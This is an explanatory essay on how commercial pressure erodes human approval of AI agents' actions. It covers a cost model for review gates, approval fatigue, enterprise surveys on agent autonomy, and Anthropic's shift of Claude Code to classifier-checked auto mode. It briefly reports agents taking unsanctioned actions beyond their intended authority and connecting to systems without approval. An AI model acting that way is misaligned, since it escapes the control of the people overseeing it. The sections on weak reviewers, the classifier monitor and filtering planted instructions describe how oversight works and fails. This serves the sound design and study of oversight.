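# Commercial pressure and how fast enterprises grant autonomy to AI agents

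## What an AI agent may do unasked, and what each check costs

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write that agents pursue goals on behalf of a human principal, the economist's term for someone who delegates a task. A company that uses an agent has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve, correct or take over.

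Each approval takes time and money, so companies have a reason to require fewer of them, and the firms that sell agents have their own reasons to want fewer. A common compromise is staged autonomy, in which an agent starts with little authority and gains more in steps. How well these steps test reliability depends on what someone must show about the agent before it moves up. If little evidence is required, the steps are closer to a deployment schedule.

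### One refund

A hypothetical firm sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and lets an AI agent handle refunds. A restaurant cancels an order for ovens and asks for its $20,000 back. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and calls a payment tool that sends the money. The agent needs permissions to do this, meaning technical access to read the order records and issue payments.

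The firm can place an approval gate before the last step, so that the agent drafts the refund and waits for an employee to approve it. The firm can also rely on rollback, which means undoing an action and restoring the earlier state. Rollback works well for a wrong entry in the order database if a backup exists, but it works badly for money that has already reached a stranger's bank account, and it can't undo an email the customer has read.

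Gates are only one way to oversee an agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering the agent while it works. The equipment firm could use any of these, but a Friday audit can correct a mistaken refund from Monday only if the firm can still get the money back.

What an agent is able to do, what its permissions let it do, and what company policy allows are three different things, though discussions of agents often confuse them. The refund agent may be able to write a valid payment instruction for any sum. Its login may let it pay out up to $50,000, and the policy may require a supervisor's approval for anything above $500. If that policy appears only in the agent's instructions, the model could misread it and send $20,000, because the payment system would accept the order.

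Some operators deliberately let agents do much less than they are able to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a working website where the agent submits every change as a list of edits for a person to inspect, and can neither write to the live database nor publish a page. Agents can also have wider access than their intended authority. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) recounts security tests in which such access let agents take unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their test environment.

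Ordinary access control does not close that gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into rights over data, inferences, tools and actions, and points out that access control governs only the data. For example, a firm can decide which order records its agent can open without deciding what the agent may pay.

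### When a review pays for itself

A simple model shows when a company has a financial reason to keep an approval gate. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it goes through. Let *q* be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Let *s* be the share of the loss that falls on the company, and *c* the cost of one review, including the cost of delay. Review pays for the company when

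*p × q × s × L > c*.

Suppose one refund in 2,000 goes to an impostor, each such refund loses $20,000, and a review costs $2. Without review, the expected loss per refund is $10. The other two terms determine how much of that $10 a review saves the company.

| Reviewer and liability | Catch rate (*q*) | Company's share (*s*) | Loss that review saves the company | Net of the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
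| Attentive, company bears all | 80% | 100% | $8.00 | +$6.00 |
| Inattentive, company bears all | 15% | 100% | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Attentive, company bears a fifth | 80% | 20% | $1.60 | −$0.40 |
| Inattentive, company bears a fifth | 15% | 20% | $0.30 | −$1.70 |

Only in the top row does the company gain by keeping the gate. The agent is equally dangerous in all four.

Poor review therefore weakens the case for review, and a manager who drops a gate because employees click through it may be reasoning correctly. But the manager also needs to consider whether better review would be worth its cost, a step that is easy to leave out. If the firm bears the whole loss, raising the catch rate from 15% to 80% is worth $6.50 per refund, so it should be willing to spend a good deal on better reviewing before it drops the gate. If it bears a fifth of the loss, the same improvement is worth $1.30, and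 the gate still does not cover its cost.

The firm can also use the formula to decide which refunds need a gate. With an attentive reviewer and full liability, review breaks even at a loss of $5,000, so the firm could let smaller refunds through and hold larger ones for review. If better rollback let the firm recover three quarters of the money from every misdirected refund, the loss would fall from $20,000 to $5,000, and the gate would only break even.

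*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of this rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Under that version, review has the lower expected loss when the chance of error, *p*, exceeds *r + c/L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. If the reviewer catches a share *q* of errors and adds none, *r* equals *p*(1 − *q*), and the condition reduces to *p × q × L > c*, the formula above for a company that bears the whole loss. The published version also covers reviewers who introduce errors. If they introduce more than they remove, review is not worth paying for, however large *L* is.

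### The catch rate is not a constant

In the model, *q* is a number the company can look up, but much of the published work suggests that *q* depends on the other terms, mostly in an unhelpful direction.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the evidence on approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine requests. A careful approver has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and past actions. Agents produce this material faster than people can read it. The paper also draws on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An employee of the equipment firm who approves 200 refunds a day will meet a harmful one about every ten working days.

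The result does not depend on fatigue. In the formal model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational person who trusts the AI will sometimes accept its answer even though their own would more likely be right, because the effort of working it out outweighs the small gain. An employer could try to pay for that effort, but if pay depends on accuracy, the payment needed to keep a person attentive grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes this difficulty, which Bastani and Cachon formalised in 2025. Suppose the refund reviewer values the effort of each careful reading at a dollar, and careful reading raises the catch rate from 15% to 80%. A bonus for each caught error would have to exceed $3,000 to justify the effort. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the bonus would have to exceed $30,000. The paper proposes sentinel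 auditing, which adds extra checks on the reviewer at a rate the employer sets, so that the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

So *p* and *q* tend to fall together. As an agent becomes more reliable, review becomes less valuable, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

The decline may also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can switch it from one to the other. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment with an AI reviewer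 checking figures in company briefs. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer went from no checking to full checking, with little in between. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a mistaken belief about *p* can be enough to ruin *q*.

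Errors must be corrected as well as flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on the US food-assistance programme, assumes that software flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. This gives a catch rate of 64%, which falls to 48% if either rate drops to 60%. Failed corrections still take up review time, and the software never flags some kinds of error.

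Researchers in this area have mostly studied people who review suggestions, such as a proposed line of code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that few have tested whether the findings apply to agents that act through a long series of steps. The findings probably do apply broadly, but the size of the effect is less certain.

### What a review costs

The $2 review cost in the example is also too simple, because each review delays other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay as a congestion price on reviewer time. The busier the queue, the riskier a draft has to look before reviewing it is worth the delay. At the equipment firm, the same refund might be worth reviewing in a quiet week but not in January, when restaurants return their Christmas equipment.

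Whether an AI tool saves time under full review also depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that it does when checking is much faster than producing, as when software copies fields out of a document. When checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as in work that calls for judgement, full review uses up the time saved. A reviewer can quickly match a refund to an order number but needs longer to decide whether an oven failed through misuse, and the pressure to skip review will be greatest for decisions of the second kind.

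Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the broadest treatment of these costs in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The verification cost is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn the true outcome, divided by the expert's experience. Verification is affordable when this cost is below a budget *B*, the most that the deployer will pay for safety. They argue that companies will often automate tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they place in a "Runaway Risk Zone".

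This supports the simple model, since *B* plays much the same role as *p × q × s × L*, but it complicates *c*. If a decision's faults take years to appear, the reviewer who signed it off is answerable for it all that time, so the signature can be expensive even if the reading takes ten minutes. Checks may also cost more as agents spread, because people learn to judge refunds by handling them. A firm that automates the routine cases may have nobody experienced enough to check the hard ones in a few years.

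Another AI system could do the reviewing instead. If an automatic check costs two cents, it breaks even in the refund example at a catch rate of 0.2%, so even a check that misses most errors can be worth its cost. Catalini and colleagues warn, however, that the agent and the checker may share blind spots. The catch rate that a company measures on ordinary errors would then overstate the rate on the errors this particular agent makes.

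### Who gains and who pays

The vendor gains from autonomy because an agent that waits for approval gets less done. Under outcome-based pricing, where the customer pays for each completed task, the vendor may also earn nothing from a case that goes to a person. The buyer saves *c* on every action. A manager with a target for AI adoption gets credit for usage, which is not in the formula, and may personally bear very little of *L*. Huang and colleagues show that such a gap is enough to cause trouble, because workers who weigh only their own effort and losses can rationally delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view, even when the AI has raised the success rate.

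Others bear the consequences of an agent's errors. If the equipment firm pays an impostor and then also pays the restaurant, the firm bears the loss. If the firm's terms of sale make the restaurant responsible for recovering the money, the restaurant bears it. An agent that sends one customer's bank details to another can harm people who never dealt with it.

Of 10,000 refunds under the third row of the table, about five will be harmful, and an attentive reviewer would stop four of them. If the firm bears a fifth of the loss, dropping the review saves it $20,000 in reviewing costs and adds $16,000 in expected losses. The firm is therefore right to calculate that it gains $4,000, while its customers take on $64,000 in expected losses.

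Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for whole markets. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own checking but captures only part of the benefit. As the share of the damage it must bear approaches zero, so does its verification effort. They want liability rules and compulsory insurance to raise that share. The argument is theoretical, and they only sketch this part, leaving its full formal treatment to a later version. According to an MIT Sloan article about their work, the pattern is already familiar in software, where people try to review AI-written code line by line, fall behind, and "often, the code ships anyway."

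### How much evidence would justify removing a gate

If review stops being worthwhile once *p* is low enough, a company needs a way to tell when it is. Lijo gives an example in which an undetected error takes ten hours to fix and finding one takes five minutes on average. In that case, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone must check 352 drafts in full and find no errors. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean checks needed is three divided by the target rate.

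The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent. A firm that bears the whole loss should drop the gate when *p × q*, the rate at which the reviewer stops a bad refund, falls below 1 in 10,000. The firm can observe this rate, and confirming that it is below the threshold takes about 30,000 reviews in a row without a catch, which cost $60,000 at $2 each. The number of clean reviews that is enough for the firm falls in proportion to its share of the loss. If it bears only a fifth, the threshold is 1 in 2,000 and about 6,000 clean reviews are enough.

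An inattentive reviewer makes the trial even easier to pass, because the approval log records a missed error the same way as a safe action. The original agent, which sends one refund in 2,000 to an impostor, has about a 9% chance of finishing the trial of 6,000 reviews with a clean record if the reviewer catches 80% of bad refunds. If the reviewer catches only 15%, the chance rises to about 64%.

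## What enterprise surveys say about agents acting without approval

Companies do not publish how many decisions require human approval, and they rarely announce when they drop a requirement, such as a supervisor's signature on refunds. Outsiders therefore mostly learn how much authority agents have from surveys of managers. The results from 2025 and 2026 differ widely. In one survey, 70% of organisations had handed AI decisions that used to need a person's approval. In another, nearly 80% still kept people in charge of approvals, and in a third, no company fully allowed agents to act alone.

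Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in what they ask. When they ask about roughly the same action, their results are closer than their headlines suggest. By the second half of 2026, about three in ten organisations seem to have accepted some unreviewed changes to live systems by AI agents, and fewer accepted anything broader.

### The fall from 75% to 56%

The technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed its readers about agent reliability in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether an agent may put a code or system change into production, meaning the live system that customers or staff use, after automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of August respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a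 year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August figure combines practice with plans. Of the organisations that deploy agents, 32% already let specific low-risk agents or changes through without review, and 24% were still building the capability. The survey had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at organisations with no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. For a random sample of that size the margin of error would be

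1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 118) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points either way. This was not a random sample. The respondents were readers and panel members who chose to answer, and a separate group answered in July.

Plumb gives no sample size for July, but a fall of 19 points would exceed the usual margin of error even if the July sample had included only 30 organisations with agents. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The bigger doubt is whether the two groups came from similar companies.

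Plumb checks one difference between the July and August samples. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Among these decision-makers at organisations with agents, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix does not explain the decline. The new mix should have raised the overall figure. In July, 88% of final decision-makers and 75% of everyone said yes, which implies that about 65% of the others did. If nobody's views had changed, August's larger share of decision-makers would have raised the total to about 77%, assuming that decision-makers were as common among organisations with agents as in the whole sample. However, the August decision-makers numbered at most 74, so the 61% has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

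Other results suggest that the samples differed in ways that job titles do not show. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Plumb treats this as growing adoption, but companies seldom adopt testing software that fast, and it seems more likely that the August group contained more OpenAI customers. The share of respondents who named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. If twice as many companies had decided to keep their reviewers, some would presumably have budgeted for it.

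VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports its June results as shares of all 157 respondents, including those without agents, so the fair comparison is with all 140 respondents in August.

| Unreviewed production changes | June | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% | −7 points |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% | −13 points |
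| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% | +13 points |

For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on each change would be about ten points. The fall in plans exceeds that margin, but the fall in actual practice does not. So if companies did become more cautious that summer, they mostly shelved plans to remove human review. There is little sign that companies that had already removed it brought it back.

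### The tests that replace the reviewer

VentureBeat's question is unusual because it specifies what replaces the reviewer, which is a passed automated test. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that an agent or AI feature had passed and then caused a customer-facing failure within the previous year. The June figure was 50% of all respondents, or about 54% of those whose organisations ran tests.

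These are percentages of companies, so a firm that released forty features and saw one fail counts the same as a firm whose only release failed. A manager therefore can't use the 61% to work out how often agents go wrong after passing. The manager needs that rate, *p* in the earlier model, to decide whether a gate is worth having.

Only 5% of the June respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and their most common complaint was that its results matched real outcomes poorly. In July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share that fully trusted it had nearly tripled, but the rate of failures after passed tests had not changed. Companies that had experienced such a failure were also the most likely to remove people from the loop. VentureBeat suggests that failures speed up autonomy, but companies that release many agents will tend to have both more failures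 and more automation, even if the failures don't affect their decisions to automate.

A company that removes the reviewer depends on monitoring to notice mistakes. In June, 51% of respondents monitored only whether the agent was working, such as whether it responded and how much it cost, and 23% checked whether its answers were right. If an agent at a firm in the larger group sent a refund to an impostor, the firm would record it as a completed task.

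### Bigger changes and smaller numbers

PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, recorded a larger change in the opposite direction over three months. In August 2025 it surveyed 60 chief product officers at US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Its report *From Zero to Beta* (2025) says 98% were not at all ready to give fully autonomous agents access to core systems. By November, its later report *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) says, the share refusing agents "meaningful autonomy" had dropped from 98.3% to 63.3%.

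In samples of 60, that is a change from 59 people to 38. The change is too large to be due to chance, but PYMNTS Intelligence described the question differently in the two reports. The earlier report described it as being about access to core systems for fully autonomous agents, and the later one as being about "meaningful autonomy". The later report also uses access to directories as an example of the new openness, but an agent can have that access and still need approval for every action. The results for individual industries come from very few people. The published percentages are consistent with a November sample that included 13 technology firms, so the 30.8% of them ready to grant "full access" would be four respondents.

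Half a year later, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May survey of 60 senior technology executives, again at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. The only companies that let agents carry out actions were 5% of the retailers, and they required human approval. In the earlier survey, product chiefs in several industries reported what they were willing to let agents do, while in May technology executives in the goods trades described their limits, so the two surveys don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the May results fit badly with the January claim that the winners would be companies that trust agents "enough to take their hands off the wheel."

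The analyst firm HFS Research and Genpact, which sells outsourcing and AI services, surveyed 545 senior executives. HFS's *Autonomy requires trust in AI* reports that nearly 80% of enterprises still operate agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions. However, the underlying chart shows the highest level of autonomy that enterprises are comfortable operating, not the level they currently use. That level was assisted execution for 34% and supervised autonomy for 29%, a total of 63%. HFS reaches nearly 80% by adding the 14% that were not comfortable with any autonomy. The remaining 22% accepted autonomy within one domain or more broadly.

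The same executives also named the most advanced kind of agent their organisation had deployed or was developing. For 34%, this was an agent that acts across workflows with little or no human involvement, more than the 22% who were comfortable with that much independence. The categories do not match exactly, but some companies may be building agents that their own executives would hesitate to let act so independently.

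HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* reports a survey of 505 decision-makers, run with the IT services company Infosys. It places 80% of enterprises in the two earliest of four "maturity" stages. This does not confirm the earlier 80% figure, because HFS defines the stages by tools, data, governance and ownership as well as by trust. A more relevant result is that only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

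Illumio, which sells software for containing cyberattacks, reports much more delegation. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers Illumio surveyed said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that 29% of respondents were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions.

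A survey by Darktrace, another security company, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions against threats on its own, while 70% required human approval. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey covered by Fortune (2025), 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously.

In the table, quotation marks enclose a publisher's own wording, and the other questions are paraphrases.

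| Survey | Sponsor or partner | Respondents | Question or measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August 2026 (Plumb) | VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members | Whether agents may make production changes on automated evaluation alone | 27% already allow some; 20% building towards it |
| PYMNTS Intelligence, August 2025 | PYMNTS | 60 chief product officers, large US firms | Readiness "to grant core-system access to fully autonomous agents" | 98% not at all ready |
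| PYMNTS Intelligence, November 2025 | PYMNTS | 60 chief product officers, large US firms | Willingness to grant agents "meaningful autonomy" | 63.3% refuse |
| PYMNTS, May 2026 | PYMNTS | 60 technology executives in wholesale, retail and construction | What access agents have | 85% to 100% look-up only, by industry |
| HFS Research, 2026 | Genpact | 545 senior executives, Fortune 2000 firms | "highest autonomy level they are comfortable operating" | 22% domain-level or broad |
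| HFS Research, 2026 | Infosys | 505 decision-makers, Global 2000 firms | "What best describes the current capability of your most advanced AI agent?" | 60% one task or multi-step logic |
| Illumio, 2026 (Zorz) | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Whether AI now takes decisions and actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% yes |
| Darktrace | Darktrace | Security professionals | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" (SOC: security operations centre) | 14% high |
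| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 (Fortune) | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 business and technology leaders | Whether they trust agents to run core processes autonomously | 6% fully |

### Why the answers conflict

One company can truthfully give survey answers that seem incompatible. Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm lets its agent pay refunds below $500 and sends larger ones to a supervisor. A year ago a person approved every refund, so the firm belongs to Illumio's 70%. Its executives might well choose "supervised autonomy" in the HFS survey. They would not say they fully trust agents with core processes, and they would answer no to VentureBeat's question about unreviewed production changes, because a refund doesn't change any code.

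The survey results are closer together when the questions concern similar actions. In August, 27% of all VentureBeat's respondents already let some low-risk agents change production systems without human validation. In Illumio's survey, 29% were comfortable with unsupervised code changes. Illumio also found that 56% of its respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and 47% of this group, or at least 26% of the whole sample, permitted autonomous AI actions in production. The three measures differ slightly, but results this close from differently recruited samples are better evidence than any of the headlines.

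Some of the figures count plans as well as current practice, which inflates them. VentureBeat's 75% and 56% both include companies that had not yet let an agent make changes without review. Among the goods firms PYMNTS surveyed, every wholesaler limited agents to look-up access, yet wholesalers were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal.

The results also depend on which companies are counted. In August, 47% of all VentureBeat's respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, compared with 56% of those with agents. Deloitte surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026 and included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, which excludes the most reluctant companies. Over longer periods, counting only companies that use agents can even reverse a trend. If cautious companies start using agents late and keep tight controls,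 the share of users that allow unreviewed actions will fall even though no company has withdrawn any authority.

Survey respondents may not know how much autonomy their organisation's agents have. Darktrace found that 18% of executives believed their organisation gave AI high autonomy, against 14% of respondents overall, and suggests that leaders may overestimate what their teams have deployed. Respondents could easily underestimate it too. Illumio found that about half of organisations can't audit every agent action, and 26% of respondents said that an agent or AI tool had connected to systems without security approval. A manager at such a company who reports that people approve everything is describing the policy, not necessarily what the agents do. These surveys collected opinions rather than logs of agents' actions, which would settle the question.

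Even when a survey accurately reports that humans approve an agent's actions, it doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Darktrace's 70% with human approval may include both analysts who investigate each proposed action and analysts who click "approve" two hundred times a day. The surveys would count both as human control. If approval fatigue is as common as the research suggests, these figures understate how much agents do without effective review.

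Sponsors probably influence the questions and headlines more than the answers. Genpact and Infosys, which sell help with adopting AI, supported reports that treat low autonomy as a problem of organisational readiness. The report from Illumio, which sells containment, treats high autonomy as a problem of weak boundaries. Yet Illumio's data could also have supported the headline that about seven in ten security decision-makers are not comfortable with AI deploying code unsupervised, and HFS could have announced that a third of large enterprises have or are developing agents that act with little human involvement. VentureBeat has a commercial interest too, since it also produces the conference VB Transform, as its *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* discloses.

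### What the builders of agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, who are more likely than a purchasing executive to know how a system works. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew 306 valid responses, of which the researchers kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. They found that 68% of the deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

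The interviews suggest that this is often deliberate. Teams gave up some capability for more control because reliability was their hardest problem. Some released an agent to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and colleagues could watch it. Agents that served customers usually supported an expert, who checked the final output. These findings are closer to the cautious results from HFS and PYMNTS than to Illumio's 70%.

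However, the number of steps an agent takes is only a rough measure of its authority. The refund agent finishes in four steps, well under the limit of ten, and may lose $20,000. An agent that reads 500 contracts and writes a summary takes far more steps but can do much less harm. The study therefore gives a good idea of how long agents work alone, but not of what they are allowed to do in that time.

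The numbers are also less precise than they look. All the survey questions were optional, and several drew between 53 and 69 answers. With 60 answers, the margin of error on the 68% figure would be about 12 points even in a random sample, and Pan and colleagues instead recruited through a Berkeley summit and online course, an industry meetup and professional networks. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The fieldwork is also dated. The interviewed teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so a ten-step limit that made sense then may no longer be in use.

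Builders' motives suggest that the limits on agents will loosen. Among those with deployed systems, 80% said they built agents to increase productivity and 72% to reduce hours of human work, while only 12% cited reducing risk. A team that has promised to save working hours has a reason to keep letting the agent run longer before someone steps in. The evidence for doing so is mostly informal, since 75% of the interviewed teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users.

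### How fast authority is growing

Very few of these surveys measured authority more than once. PYMNTS Intelligence found a sharp rise in willingness over three months of 2025, and VentureBeat found a sharp fall, mostly in plans, over one month of 2026. Illumio asked respondents to compare the present with their memory of a year before. This is a weak way to measure change because people tend to remember approvals that annoyed them better than ones nobody enforced.

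Surveys document the use of agents better than whether those agents need approval to act. McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. These figures don't measure approval, but wider use can increase unreviewed action even if no company loosens its rules. If 30% of the large companies scaling agents let them take some actions unreviewed in both years, the share of all large companies with such agents would have risen from about 8% to 12%.

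Agents' authority probably grew between mid-2025 and late 2026, mainly because more large companies used agents and allowed them a few low-risk actions. The evidence for a general move to broad autonomy is weak. HFS found that only 10% of large enterprises were comfortable with it, and the most dramatic evidence of a surge is a shift in answers among 21 product chiefs, which could reflect either changed minds or different respondents.

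None of the surveys can measure how fast enterprises are granting agents autonomy. That would require asking the same companies the same question about the same action every year, preferably checking their answers against logs. VentureBeat's question about production changes is specific enough to repeat, but each wave has new volunteers, so a 19-point swing in a month may reflect who happened to answer.

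## Claude Code and the move from human approval to automatic checks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published data on what users of its agent Claude Code actually approve, whereas surveys record what managers believe about their agents. Claude Code edits a developer's files, runs commands on the developer's computer and uses the internet. At the start of 2026, it asked for approval before most of these actions unless the user had changed its settings. Since late September, new interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the actions instead.

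Anthropic published its test results when it began changing the default, so outsiders can examine the evidence it thought sufficient. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic set out to show that auto mode is at least as safe as the average user who answers permission prompts. That standard depends on how well the average user reviews prompts, and the average user reviews them badly.

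### What experienced users did under the old default

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

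Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in strategy. Users who approve each step rarely need to stop the agent partway, while those who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Most interruptions were not about danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

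Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's uninterrupted working time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so most users would have noticed no change. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

The old default probably explains part of that gap. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic notes that Claude Code required manual approval unless users changed its settings, and that some of the shift may reflect users configuring it to suit them. If so, a new default could bring about in a day the change users had been making gradually over hundreds of sessions. That gradual change also differs from staged autonomy, because users' habits changed but nobody tested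 the agent before giving it more authority.

Independent data on how the agent and its users share control are less reassuring. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's study. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. More often they corrected it after it had finished, and interruptions and corrections together accounted for 50.2% of prompts. Developers were clearly paying attention to the results, but the agent rarely paused to ask for clarification, which Anthropic had described as an important safety mechanism.

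Anthropic also used the February study to argue against rules that would require approval of every action, saying they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A month later, it launched an alternative to such approval.

### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company called its existing default "purposefully conservative" and said that this default prevented developers from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers had switched off permission checks altogether to avoid this problem, and Anthropic presented auto mode as a safer way to work without interruption.

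At first, an administrator at a Team or Enterprise customer had to enable auto mode before employees could turn it on, according to the April version of *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code manual. Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan for individuals in May, and in early June offered it as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It became generally available on July 10.

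Some users thought Anthropic went too far that summer when, on July 1, it released a version in which the agent could ask a person for direction, wait about 60 seconds and then continue without an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature" and complained that the documentation was updated only afterwards. Two days after the release, Anthropic turned the timer off by default but kept it as an option. The same update renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual", six weeks before that mode stopped being the default for most plans.

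On August 7 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the change that day. Users who had already picked another starting mode kept it, though Anthropic would ask some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API (the interface for other companies' software) or a cloud service still had to opt in. Anthropic planned to change their default within a month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

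That took about three weeks longer than planned. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), auto mode became the starting mode for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers on September 25, and on every plan and provider on September 28. A day later it also became the default for some scripts that run unattended. The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists the wider default for version 2.1.283 and later. Administrators can still set a different starting mode or disable auto mode entirely. In April, employees on an Enterprise plan could use auto mode only if an administrator enabled it, but by October they started in it unless an administrator changed the setting.

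Anthropic has since extended this approach beyond coding, saying on October 22 that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them, and Anthropic's *Release notes* for November do not announce the change for Enterprise. Enterprise customers therefore have the new default in the coding agent but, as far as Anthropic's announcements show, not yet in the other apps.

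The October announcement says the published test data apply specifically to Claude Code, although Anthropic used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. An agent that handles email or documents can make mistakes that no coding test covers, and its users may have less practice at spotting them.

### How auto mode decides

Some actions never reach the automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in the original design the agent could read and search files freely, because this changes nothing. It could also edit files inside the project folder. Developers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so Anthropic was in effect relying on their ability to undo the edits. Most other actions went to the check, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

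The check is a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. It is instructed to consider what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a developer might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). That request doesn't clearly authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share, so the classifier should block the deletion, even though the agent has permission to carry it out and is trying to help.

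Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations and its tools' output. This prevents the decision from being influenced by a persuasive but mistaken justification, or by instructions that an outsider may have planted in a web page. A separate filter looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them. However, the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If the agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

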